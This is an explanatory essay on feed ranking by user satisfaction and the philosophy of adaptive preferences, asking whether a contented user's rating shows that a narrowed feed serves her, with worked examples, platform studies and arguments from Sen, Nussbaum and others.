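# Adaptive preferences and feed ranking: whether user satisfaction shows that a feed serves its users

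## How feeds are ranked on satisfaction, and what an adaptive preference is

A feed is the sequence of posts, videos or articles that a platform selects and orders for one user. For years, platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X ordered feeds mainly by engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, watching, liking and sharing. Several now also ask a sample of users how satisfying, interesting or worthwhile they found a post, and use the answers to help order the feed. These answers, and models' predictions of them, are satisfaction signals, and ordering a feed partly by them is satisfaction-based ranking.

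Ranking a feed on user satisfaction rests on the assumption that the feed serves satisfied users well. Philosophers have a general reason to doubt this, because someone who can get only a little may come to want no more and then report being content. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted in this way to what a person can get or has been given. If users' preferences adapt to their feeds, a high satisfaction score may reflect that adjustment and be little evidence of how well the feed serves them.

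### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Most large platforms build a feed in much the same way. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, among others, describes the common design. Moderators and automated classifiers first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Slower models score each candidate for this user at this moment, and the system selects those with the highest scores. Many systems then reorder the selection so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

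Facebook's Feed still follows this outline. Meta, which owns Facebook, says it collects an "inventory" of every recent post from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and feeds thousands of facts about the user and the posts into more than 100 prediction models. A lightweight model first narrows the inventory to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. For short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* gives a figure of 10 to 100. X (2026) says in the notes to its published code that it draws candidates both from accounts a user follows and from accounts the user doesn't follow, then ranks them together with a single model.

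The score itself is usually a weighted sum. X is a plain case. Its system estimates how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, share it or linger on it, and also how likely he or she is to mute the author or report the post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains. Everything on heise online's list is something users do in the app. A platform that ranks on satisfaction adds one more term, for something users say:

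score(u, v) = w₁·p₁(u, v) + w₂·p₂(u, v) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, v) + wₛ·ŝ(u, v)

In this formula, u is the user and v is the post. Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is the weight the platform gives it. In the last term, ŝ is the answer a model predicts this user would give if surveyed about this post, and wₛ is the weight on that answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how the last term can affect a ranking. Suppose either a report on the town council's budget or a twenty-second clip could take the top place in a user's feed. The clip is more engaging, but the user is more likely to rate the report highly.

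| | Weighted engagement, summed | Predicted chance of a high rating | Score if wₛ = 1 | Score if wₛ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council report | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 2.83 |
| Short clip | 1.22 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 2.57 |

The order flips at a weight of about 2. Whether satisfaction meaningfully affects a platform's ranking therefore depends on a weight that outsiders seldom see. Meta names its models and sorts them into three groups by how well they indicate value, but doesn't give their weights. The prediction that a user will find a post worth their time is in the middle group, below the predictions of clicking, sharing and viewing time.

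### What the platforms ask, and where the answers go

YouTube relied on clicks until it found that people clicked on videos they did not go on to watch. In 2012 it added viewing time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also sit through hours of video they later regret. So, as YouTube explained in 2021, it began asking viewers to give a video they had watched one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five as "valued watchtime". YouTube uses these ratings to train a model that predicts how viewers who never saw the survey would answer, and withholds some real answers from the training to check the predictions. Its help pages still list the surveys among the primary signals for recommendations, and it tells creators that the system has two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction".

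Facebook's best-known survey question is "Is this post worth your time?", which the company introduced in 2019 (Gupta, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, 2021). For Reels, Facebook's short videos, the question is "To what extent does this video match your interests?", answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta wanted these answers because its older rules of thumb were right only 48.3 per cent of the time when they marked a video as a match for someone's interests (*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). A small model trained on the survey answers raised that figure to 63.2 per cent. The model's prediction is now part of the final ranking formula for Reels, where a high value gives a video a modest boost and a low one pushes it down.

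Asking about interests is already a little different from asking about satisfaction. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared three questions on a large video feed in 18 countries, with between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. Two were the worth-your-time and interest questions, and the third, a new one, asked how likely users were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this". Answers to the new question correlated at about 0.6 with answers to each of the older ones, but only the new question significantly improved predictions of who would return the next day, raising their accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. The answer most useful to a company for predicting return visits is thus a user's forecast of their own habits, which is closer to a measure of loyalty than to a judgement of whether the time was well spent.

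Bakhshi and colleagues then used predicted answers to the new question in a variant of the formula above. If their model gave a video more than a 76 per cent chance of a favourable answer, the video received a fixed bonus. If the chance was below 38 per cent, the video lost points, and the lower the chance, the more it lost. Videos between the two thresholds kept their old scores.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks viewers directly, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can tap satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain once they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and that viewers answer it fewer than 2 per cent of the times it appears. That leaves fewer than one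 answer for every 10,000 views. To stop the far more numerous clicks and viewing times from swamping these answers, the engineers train a separate part of the model on the answers and use it to correct the main ranking model as that model learns. Satisfaction therefore affects the ranking through the model's weights, rather than through a separate survey term in the score that orders the videos.

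Companies also use survey answers to decide between versions of a feed. Engineers assign some users at random to a new version, leave the rest on the old one, compare the averages and keep the version that scores better. When Meta tested its interest model on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. In Kuaishou's trial, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 per cent in one setting and 0.5 per cent in the other, and viewing time also rose. Neither company had to choose between satisfaction and engagement, because the two rose together.

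Kuaishou's trial lasted seven days, and the one by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted fourteen. But Stray and colleagues say users may need three to six months to adapt fully to a change in what a platform recommends. A test of one or two weeks measures people who have barely begun to get used to the new feed.

### The fox, the grapes and the reader

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox leaps at grapes on a high vine, fails to reach them, and walks off saying that they are not ripe yet and he does not need sour grapes. The story gives no reason for his change of opinion except that he could not have the grapes. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable as his model of adaptive preference, and the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a related worry about people who have learned from deprivation to expect little.

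A reader might follow her local newspaper on a social platform. At first her feed shows several of the paper's reports a day, on the council, schools and bus routes, among posts from friends. Short clips hold her attention a little longer, so they score a little higher, and month by month they replace the reports. Nobody announces the change, and she never asks for it. The newspaper still publishes and she could still open its page, so its reports remain in her option set, which is everything she could realistically see or choose, whether or not the feed shows it. A year later, she rates her feed 4 out of 5 in a survey.

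That is a good mark by the platforms' conventions. YouTube would count four stars as time well spent, and Bakhshi and colleagues coded a 4 as favourable. If her judgement of single posts has moved in the same direction, the ranking will reflect that too. Suppose the predicted chance of a high rating has risen from 0.45 to 0.60 for the clip in the table above and fallen from 0.70 to 0.55 for the council report. The clip now leads on both engagement and satisfaction, so no increase in the weight on the survey term would put the report above it.

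Her 4 could have several explanations. One is sour grapes, which means thinking less of something because one knows it is out of reach. She noticed that the reports had gone and assumed the platform no longer carried them. Because she thought she couldn't get them, she came to think less of them, concluding that local news was mostly trivial anyway.

With lowered expectations, by contrast, a person judges what she gets by a standard that has dropped to match it. The reader may think as highly of local reporting as she ever did, and might readily choose a good piece on a school closure over an hour of clips if offered both. But the survey asks her to rate a feed, and hers does well compared with what she has learned to expect of feeds.

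In a case of unawareness, she doesn't want something because she has never come across it or doesn't know it is available. Perhaps the reports thinned out so slowly that she didn't notice them disappear, and it doesn't occur to her that a feed could carry them. A neighbour who joined the platform after the change would be a purer case, because she has never seen a report there. Both women lack information, but neither has talked herself out of wanting anything or lowered her standards.

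Feed users are more likely to be unaware of what they are missing than the fox in the fable, who could see the grapes. When a rough model drops a post from the candidates, or a ranking model places it four hundredth, nothing on the user's screen shows that it is missing. A user can have sour grapes only about posts she knows she is missing, and on a platform it takes some effort to find out what those are.

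There are also innocent explanations, since tastes and circumstances can change in a year. The reader may have found that she enjoys clips, or she may have started getting the newspaper in print and no longer need its reports on her phone. A change in preference that follows a change in the feed is therefore not necessarily an adaptation to it. She gives the same 4 on the survey in all of these cases, so her rating can't distinguish between them.

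### Narrowed feeds and degraded feeds

A narrowed feed shows a smaller range of subjects, sources or formats than it could. The reader's feed has certainly narrowed, because it has lost a source, several subjects and most of its long articles. A degraded feed shows items that are worse, by some stated standard, than others it could show, so whether hers has also degraded depends on the standard. It is much worse than it was at telling her about the council decisions that affect her, but it may be better at making her laugh on the bus.

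A narrow feed can be excellent, as it may be for a chess player who asks for nothing but chess. A feed can also get worse without narrowing, for example if it still covers politics, sport, science and local affairs but replaces careful reports with hasty rewrites of them. Anyone who argues that satisfaction hides a feed's narrowing therefore still has to show that the narrowing makes the user worse off, and say by what standard.

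### Evidence of a good and the good itself

The reader's rating of 4 could count in the feed's favour in two ways. It could be evidence that the feed is good for her, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Adaptation is one way such evidence could mislead. Alternatively, being satisfied with the feed could be all it takes for the feed to be good for her. This second claim is closely related to preferentism, the theory that a person's good consists in getting what he or she prefers. On such a view, an honest and well-informed rating can't be wrong about whether the feed is good for her, but a preferentist must still say whether the preferences that count are those she had a year ago or those she has now.

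Meta treats satisfaction as evidence of value to the user. It calls each of its predictions a potential indicator of value and says it wants the app to be valuable to people in the long term. Li and colleagues instead define the purpose of Kuaishou's ranking as maximising the user's "true satisfaction" and name no further good that this serves, though they are stating an engineering target and not a theory of welfare.

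YouTube goes furthest in separating the two. It wrote in 2021 that someone may report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it still does not want to recommend them. YouTube keeps this exception in its current policy, *Recommendations*, where it promises to raise high-quality sources on news, personal finance, medicine and science. It therefore does not treat users' satisfaction as decisive. But YouTube gives its responsibility to society as part of the reason, so the policy does not show that it thinks flat-earth videos are bad for the viewers who enjoy them.

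If satisfaction is only evidence of the user's good, a ranking that uses it relies on two inferences. The first is from the predicted survey answer to the answer the user would really give, and the second is from that answer to the user's good. Platforms test the first inference carefully. YouTube compares its predictions with survey answers it has held back, and Meta reports how often its model is right. They have mostly tested the second against behaviour. Li and colleagues found that satisfied answers went with more engagement than usual, and Bakhshi and colleagues found that their question predicted who came back the next day. Both took these results as a sign of validity. A user whose preferences had adapted would pass both behavioural tests, since she would watch the clips to the end, call them satisfying and return the next day.

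Surveys were meant to correct for the limits of behaviour as a measure of preference. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* reports, from a survey of 715 X users, that clicks and viewing time can diverge from what people say they care about. Stray and colleagues gave several reasons why behaviour is a poor guide to what people prefer, including lowered expectations. The problems they listed for surveys were the effects of wording and context, the wish to give a respectable answer, and differences between demographic groups in how they respond. They did not include lowered expectations in that list, though a person who has come to expect less will apply that lower standard when she fills in a survey as well as when she scrolls.

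The reader sincerely gave a 4 out of 5 to a feed she knows well, after a year of using it had shaped her expectations. Is her rating a reason to believe that the feed is good for her, and if so, how strong a reason?

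## The view that a satisfied user is the best evidence there is

On one view, the reader's 4 is strong evidence that her feed is good for her, and stronger than anyone else could give. She has used the feed for a year and knows what she enjoys in it and what bores her. She may still be wrong, but a platform that disregards her answer has to rely on something like her clicks or an expert's opinion of what she should read, and people who hold this view think those are worse guides. Their case draws on an audit of Twitter, a theory of what preferences are, an old defence of being content with what one can have, and how easy it is to leave a feed.

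### What asking catches and clicks miss

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for the user, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The study ran for about two weeks in February 2023 and appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

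Participants installed a browser extension that collected the ranked tweets behind an overlay, so that nobody could read them beforehand. They then reviewed both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged how far left or right it leaned and whether it was hostile to a political group.

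The table gives the average difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What participants reported | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger the participant felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the participant felt | +0.12 |
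| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political group | +0.24 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Judged by behaviour, the ranking was giving people what they wanted. But when asked, participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more overall, and they preferred the chronological ones among political tweets.

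Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the answers. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

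So asking users made the feed more pleasant and, in politics, narrower. Someone who thinks users are the best judges of their feeds can accept that, since people may sincerely prefer to hear from their own side. The small pool of tweets may also have contributed to the narrowing, because about half of it came from the engagement ranking and civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without showing participants more of their own side.

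The audit also gives some reassurance about adaptation. Every participant used Twitter at least a few times a week and so had had time to get used to its ranking, yet on average they still gave lower ratings to the political tweets it selected. Each participant also judged both sets of tweets in one sitting, so if someone's standards had fallen, they had presumably fallen for both sets, and the comparison would still hold.

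Unawareness is harder to rule out. If neither set contained any local reporting, participants' answers could not show whether they would have liked some. The chronological set was also not independent of the ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them, and that authors may learn to write what it promotes.

### Settling for less without preferring it

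Preferentism, the theory that a person's good consists in getting what she prefers, supports this view. If the theory is right, her own account of her preferences should be excellent evidence of her good. Nussbaum objected that people can come to prefer the bad conditions they live in, in which case preferentism seems to imply that those conditions are good for them.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that this objection misunderstands what preferentists mean by a preference, which is a ranking of alternatives and need not involve longing for the top one. Suppose a woman takes a badly paid job because the only alternative is no job. She may be glad to have it and not wish for a better one, but she still ranks a well-paid job higher, so she has only her second choice. Baber argues that poor women in the Global South prefer better conditions even if they do not desire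 them. Preferentism can therefore explain why they are badly off and gives a reason to change the institutions that hold them back.

Baber also considers people who have acquired a real taste for conditions that others think bad. Such people are usually better off when that taste is satisfied. If they are still badly off, it is because they can't get something they would rank higher.

The same reasoning fits the newspaper reader. She may rank a feed with both clips and local reports first, a feed with only clips second and an empty feed last. She is content with her second choice and gives it a 4. She would be worse off without the clips and better off if the reports came back.

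This reply saves preferentism but makes the survey somewhat weaker evidence. The reader's rating of 4 is good evidence that she prefers her feed to nothing. It is much weaker evidence that she prefers it to the feed she had a year ago, because she wasn't asked about that feed. A preferentist who accepts Baber's reply should therefore want surveys in which users compare feeds. The audit of Twitter came closer to this than a star rating does, since its participants judged the chosen tweets alongside tweets from another timeline.

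### Wanting what one can have

Baber's reply works best for people who still prefer something else to what they have. Other people stop wanting what they can't get, and two philosophers argue that this is often sensible.

Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), defends many preferences that other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes. He argues that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, however she came by it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), illustrates this with a woman whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game. Her parents behaved badly, but stopping her from playing now would harm her.

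By this test, the reader's liking for clips counts if she would stand by it after thinking it over, even though a ranking system produced it. A survey gives her a brief chance to think, since it interrupts her scrolling to get her verdict, but a tap on "satisfied" seven seconds into a video surely involves too little thought to meet the test. Bruckner thinks that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He also allows that people can reflect and still endorse something irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

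Breakey argues that critics of adaptive preferences have treated several different changes of mind as one. He defends one of them, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person finds that wanting something only frustrates her, has no reason to expect that to change, and stops wanting it. The fox in the fable does something worse, because he also decides without evidence that the grapes are sour. Resigned people still want the thing but conclude that they can do nothing about it or that their wants don't matter. Breakey sees resignation in one of Nussbaum's cases, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought the abuse was bad but believed that women had to put up with it.

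He claims that Hellenistic adaptation does more than prevent disappointment. An unmet want can be unpleasant in itself, and chasing it takes time a person could spend on something she can get. Adaptation also makes her more independent, since nobody can control her by granting or withholding what she no longer wants. And it need not lead her away from what is objectively good. Most people give up a childhood wish to fly and are better off for it, as Nussbaum herself accepts.

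If the reader knows that the platform won't bring back the local reports and stops wanting them there, she has acted reasonably on this account, and her rating of 4 deserves respect. But the defence requires her to be at least dimly aware that she isn't getting what she wants. A reader who never noticed the reports thinning out hasn't given anything up. The defence also excludes people who adapt because they don't know what opportunities they have, such as a reader who doesn't know she could still get local reports from the newspaper, which publishes every day.

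Breakey adds that an adapted preference is a good basis for deciding how to treat the person who holds it, but a poor one for deciding what opportunities other people should have, because their circumstances may differ. Platforms come close to ignoring this distinction when they use the ratings of a few users to train a model that ranks the feeds of millions. A user may have been wise to learn to be content with a feed of clips, but her rating may still help remove local reports from the feed of somebody who wants them.

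### The cost of leaving

Leaving a feed is far easier than leaving poverty. A user who dislikes what she sees can follow different accounts or open another app. On Instagram, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, she can tap "Following" to see only posts from accounts she follows, newest first. If she stays when leaving is this easy, her satisfaction looks less like the contentment of somebody with no alternative. Since 2023, European law has required very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and only a modest number of users have adopted it. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* reports that the industry has taken this as proof that people don't want one.

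Low uptake proves this only if people can easily find the option and know what they would gain from it. When Instagram brought back chronological feeds in 2022, users could not make one permanent and had to select it every time. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) says users still want a chronological feed of people they follow. On 4 December 2026, Bell's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* reported that Instagram had begun to let American teenagers opt out of its algorithm. The change is part of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general and does not extend to adults.

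People may also misjudge how much a better feed is worth to them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first recorded participants' preferences and then had them make choices with the help of personalised recommendations. Participants would pay something to get the better of two algorithms, but they underestimated how much they would gain from it. This gives some support to the argument from easy exit, because people care about the quality of recommendations and will pay to improve it. It also means that some will stay with a worse algorithm even when they would gain more than they lost by switching.

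The argument works less well for some kinds of adaptation than for others. A user who has merely lowered her expectations may try another feed, find it better and stay there. If the newspaper reader has sour grapes, she has decided that local news is trivial, so she has no reason to look for a setting that would restore the reports. If she never noticed that they were gone, she has no reason to look either, however easy the setting is to change.

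Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has given the platforms' account of what happens when people leave the ranked feed. He was speaking to journalists in Australia on 10 September 2026, two days after the government there announced a draft law that could force platforms to let users turn algorithms off, with fines of $100 million (Wilkes, 2026, *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*). The plan was still out for consultation (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

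*Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (Schoon, 2026) quotes a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC in which Mosseri said that the average user's experience "gets much worse" on a chronological feed. He said that companies, brands and publishers fill the feed and drown out creators and, even more, friends, and that users miss more content and spend "a lot less time on the platform". The Next Web reports that he also said engagement falls by up to 50 per cent and satisfaction scores fall steeply.

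Time spent and other engagement measures show how much people use a feed, not how satisfied they are with it. Twitter's ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer too, yet participants in the audit wanted its tweets hardly more than the chronological ones. If engagement on Instagram halves, satisfaction could therefore fall a lot or almost not at all. The Next Web similarly complains that Mosseri treated less time on Instagram as a harm to users, even though the Australian bill rests on the opposite assumption.

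The satisfaction scores are the part of his statement that supports the view. If users who switch become much less satisfied, as he says, that counts in favour of the ranked feed. But The Next Web's report includes neither the size of the fall nor how long users had been on the chronological feed when Instagram asked them. People who have just lost a feed they are used to may rate its replacement lower for that reason alone, so experiments that keep users on chronological feeds for weeks or months are more informative.

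Mosseri's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A chronological feed does favour whoever posts most, but The Next Web replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. If so, today's chronological feed is partly a product of ranking and a poor guide to what Instagram would be like without ranking. Some users also want to see what publishers post. A feed that showed the newspaper reader everything from her local paper would give her back what she had lost.

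### Preference, choice and welfare

All these arguments assume some connection between what a user says or does, what she prefers and what is good for her. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems, which select items for users, has never worked out what that connection is. Researchers usually justify these systems by saying that they estimate what users prefer and recommend items to match, and that satisfying those preferences makes users better off. Khosrowi and Beck reply that most of this research has no explicit, coherent theory of which preferences matter for welfare. It relies instead on old economic theories that conflict with decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy.

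These connections could fail. The newspaper reader may watch a clip to the end without preferring it to a council report, so her choice doesn't reflect her preference. Or she may prefer the clip only because she doesn't know that the council is about to close her daughter's school, in which case satisfying her preference does her little good.

The keywords of *Like It or Not* include "performativity", "self-fulfilling prediction" and "feedback loops", which are closely related to adaptive preferences, though the abstract does not mention adaptive preferences themselves. Suppose a ranking system predicts that a reader will like clips and shows her so many that she comes to like them. Her next rating will confirm the prediction. The engineers will record higher accuracy, though the system helped create the preference it was supposed to discover.

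A defender of surveys can concede much of this. The gap between choice and preference is mainly a problem when clicks and viewing time are used to measure what users prefer, and it was the reason for asking users directly. The gap between preference and welfare is harder to close, but a platform can learn from users' answers without a finished theory of welfare, just as a doctor can learn from asking a patient where it hurts without a finished theory of health.

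The defender can add that the user's answer carries some weight under all the main theories of welfare. If her welfare consists in pleasure, she is well placed to say whether she enjoys her feed. If it consists in getting what she prefers, she knows more about her preferences than the platform does. Some philosophers hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them, but even then she can report whether the feed tells her anything new or keeps her in touch with friends. Researchers can therefore count her 4 in the feed's favour without settling which theory is right.

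This is a good reply to the charge that surveys lack a foundation. It shows that a rating is evidence, but not that it is the best evidence. When a user has adapted, how strong that evidence is still depends on the theory of welfare. The neighbour who joined the platform after the local reports had gone may enjoy her feed thoroughly. Someone who equates welfare with pleasure could accept her rating. A preferentist who follows Baber would want to know how she ranks her feed against one with local reports, which she has never seen.

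## The view that contentment with too little proves nothing

On a second view, the neighbour's ranking of feeds doesn't settle whether hers is good for her. If she can't find out what the council is deciding about her street, she lacks something important even if she is content with her feed. Economists and philosophers developed this view to explain what is wrong with judging the lives of very poor people by how satisfied they say they are.

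### Satisfied with very little

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught him to be. Sen doubts that anyone could believe this man is doing well just because he is happy. Happiness is part of what makes a life go well, but it can't be the only part, because a person's standard of living must depend on the life they actually lead.

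Economists have traditionally measured how well off people are by their "utility", which they have defined as satisfaction, as getting what one desires, or as whatever one's choices reveal. Platforms collect data close to each of these. A star rating records satisfaction, a question about whether a user wants more posts like this one records a desire, and a click records a choice. Sen criticises all three definitions, so his argument applies to surveys as well as to clicks.

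Someone can say without contradiction that she still values a thing but has learned to be happy without it, so her satisfaction doesn't reveal what she values. Desire is closer to valuing, but people need some confidence to desire things. People whom society has treated badly may want little because they have no hope of getting more and fear disappointment. They cope, in Sen's words, by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Choices depend on motives, and people often choose things for someone else's sake. A user may watch her nephew's dull video to the end out of loyalty.

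A small formal example in the same lecture shows how a person's satisfaction and her ranking of what she gets can come apart over time. She ranks two bundles of goods the same way in both of two periods, but every bundle satisfies her less in the second. She may then receive the better bundle in the second period and still end up less satisfied than before. Lowered expectations work the other way, because any given feed now pleases the user more than it used to. Suppose the newspaper reader would give these ratings, which are invented:

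| | Feed with local reports | Feed with clips only |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 3 |
| Second year | 5 | 4 |

In the first year her feed included local reports, and now it has only clips. She rates it 4 both times, so a platform that tracks her ratings sees no change. Yet in either year she would rate the feed with reports one point higher than the feed with only clips.

Comparisons between people can go wrong for the same reason. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes a 1944 survey near Calcutta by a public health institute, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows tend to be especially short of food and health care. People who are used to being looked after may also complain sooner. A user who grew up on careful reporting might therefore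 give a 3 to a feed that her neighbour would find excellent.

Sen accepts that people's desires and choices carry some information about what they value, though with "ambiguities and systematic biases". The view is therefore best taken to mean that contentment doesn't establish that a person has enough, but that it may still count as evidence.

### What people are able to do

Counting what people have is a poor substitute for asking how they feel. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom eats more but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Food matters because of what it enables people to do and be. A person's capabilities are the things she is really able to do or be, whether or not she chooses them. On this account, counting the council reports in a feed would also be a mistake, since twenty a day don't help a user who can't understand them.

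In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) use fasting and starving to illustrate why ability matters as well as outcome. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. A user who skips the local news differs in a similar but much milder way from one who never gets the chance to see it.

Nussbaum uses the argument to oppose basing politics on preferentism, the position that all existing preferences count equally and that society should choose by adding them up. She talked to severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not thought of themselves as malnourished, because they knew no other way to live. Afterwards they washed more often, protected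 their food from flies, and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A policy based on their earlier preferences would have left the village as it was.

The women's discontent rose sharply as their lives improved. A government that judged the programme by satisfaction scores before and after might well have cancelled it. But the women were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have gone back, so they would have favoured the programme if asked to compare the two ways of life. In a case like this, Baber can reply that the women preferred the better conditions all along.

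Nussbaum thinks a theory that starts from preferences still lacks a way to distinguish these women from the child who sensibly gives up wanting to fly. In her view, only an account of what people have a right to can provide one. Her account lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's environment, which covers taking part in politics. If habit has led someone to prefer going without one of these capabilities, that preference "will not count in the social choice function", the procedure by which a society weighs what its members want.

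She asks only that people have these capabilities, and leaves them free not to use them. A platform that followed her view would make local reports easy to come across and let readers scroll past them. Her argument is also about the basic principles a country might write into its constitution. She allows that preferences may be a valuable guide to other decisions, which usually include how to order a feed.

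### Preferences people might revise

The philosopher Serene Khader makes the possibility of change part of her definition of an adaptive preference. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes her definition of it as a preference that is "inconsistent with basic flourishing", that people form "under conditions nonconducive to basic flourishing", and that "we believe people might be persuaded to transform" after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader deliberately keeps her idea of flourishing vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can work out the details together.

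The third part gives critics some chance of discovering that they were wrong. The village women changed their minds once they knew another way to live. If the newspaper reader got her local reports back for a few months and still preferred clips, that would be a reason, though not a conclusive one, to stop calling her preference adaptive. The definition requires only a belief that people might change, so a critic could always say that she needed longer.

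Khader also warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may assume that a choice among poor options shows what a person wants most. They may overlook a trade-off that circumstances force on someone, as when a woman risks HIV infection because she could lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refused him. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. A critic of the newspaper reader's feed could make any of these mistakes. The reader may watch clips because her feed offers little else, or because she has ten minutes on the bus and is too tired to read about the council's budget. Or she may swap clips with her sister every evening, and that may be how they stay close.

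### Giving the public what it wants

The Pilkington Committee, which reported on British broadcasting in 1962, made a similar argument about television. It rejected the claim that popular programmes simply gave the public what it wanted, because nobody could say that unless the public knew the whole range of what television could offer. The committee argued that viewers who saw only familiar things might in time come to like only what they knew, though they might have chosen differently from a wider range and enjoyed it more. A preferentist could accept all of this, since the committee appealed to what viewers would have chosen.

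In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a democracy need not take its citizens' preferences as given, and that citizens may vote to support serious broadcasting even though they mostly watch comedies. In *#Republic* (2017), he applied related ideas to the internet, arguing that people are not fully free if they form their preferences without encountering an adequate range of options, and that they need to come across things they did not choose in advance.

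As Nussbaum explains Sunstein's reasoning, people tend to value an object more once they own it, and laws and institutions more generally help to create people's preferences. A government therefore can't justify its institutions just by pointing to those preferences. The same circularity arises if a company's feed has led users to like clips and the company then cites that liking in the feed's defence. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, worries that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants that it helps to "induce, intensify, or narrow". Ruan proposes to judge such systems by the lasting capabilities they give people.

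Public service broadcasters such as the BBC have a fuller account of what the media owe their audiences, with principles that include independence, quality, diversity and universality. Universality means giving everyone access and offering every kind of programme, from news and education to entertainment. It also means serving minorities as well as majorities and giving people some experiences in common, so that different groups understand each other better.

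Even if a personalised feed chooses well for its user each time, over the years its choices together shape what people know and like. Neighbours may also end up with little in common. If everyone in a street saw the same report on a planned bypass, they could talk about it. With personalised feeds they may lose those conversations, and users' ratings of their own feeds would not measure that loss.

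The public service principles are partly claims about what is good for a society. A feed could serve a neighbourhood badly and still be good for a woman who enjoys it, so the principles support this view only where she loses something too, such as the chance to object to the bypass. They also apply to a broadcaster's whole output rather than to what each viewer watches. A viewer who watched only snooker was not evidence that the BBC had failed, because she could see in the listings what else was on. A feed has no listings, so its ranking largely determines what a user learns is available, as well as what she sees first.

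### The argument for feeds

Applied to feeds, the argument has five premises:

1. How good a feed is for a user depends partly on what it helps her to know and do, and not only on how she feels about it.
2. For some of these things there is a minimum, and a user who falls below it has too little even if she is content.
3. A narrowed or degraded feed can leave a user below that minimum.
4. A user in this position can become content with what she gets.
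5. She will then answer a satisfaction survey in the same way as a user who has enough.

It follows that a satisfied answer does not establish that the user has enough.

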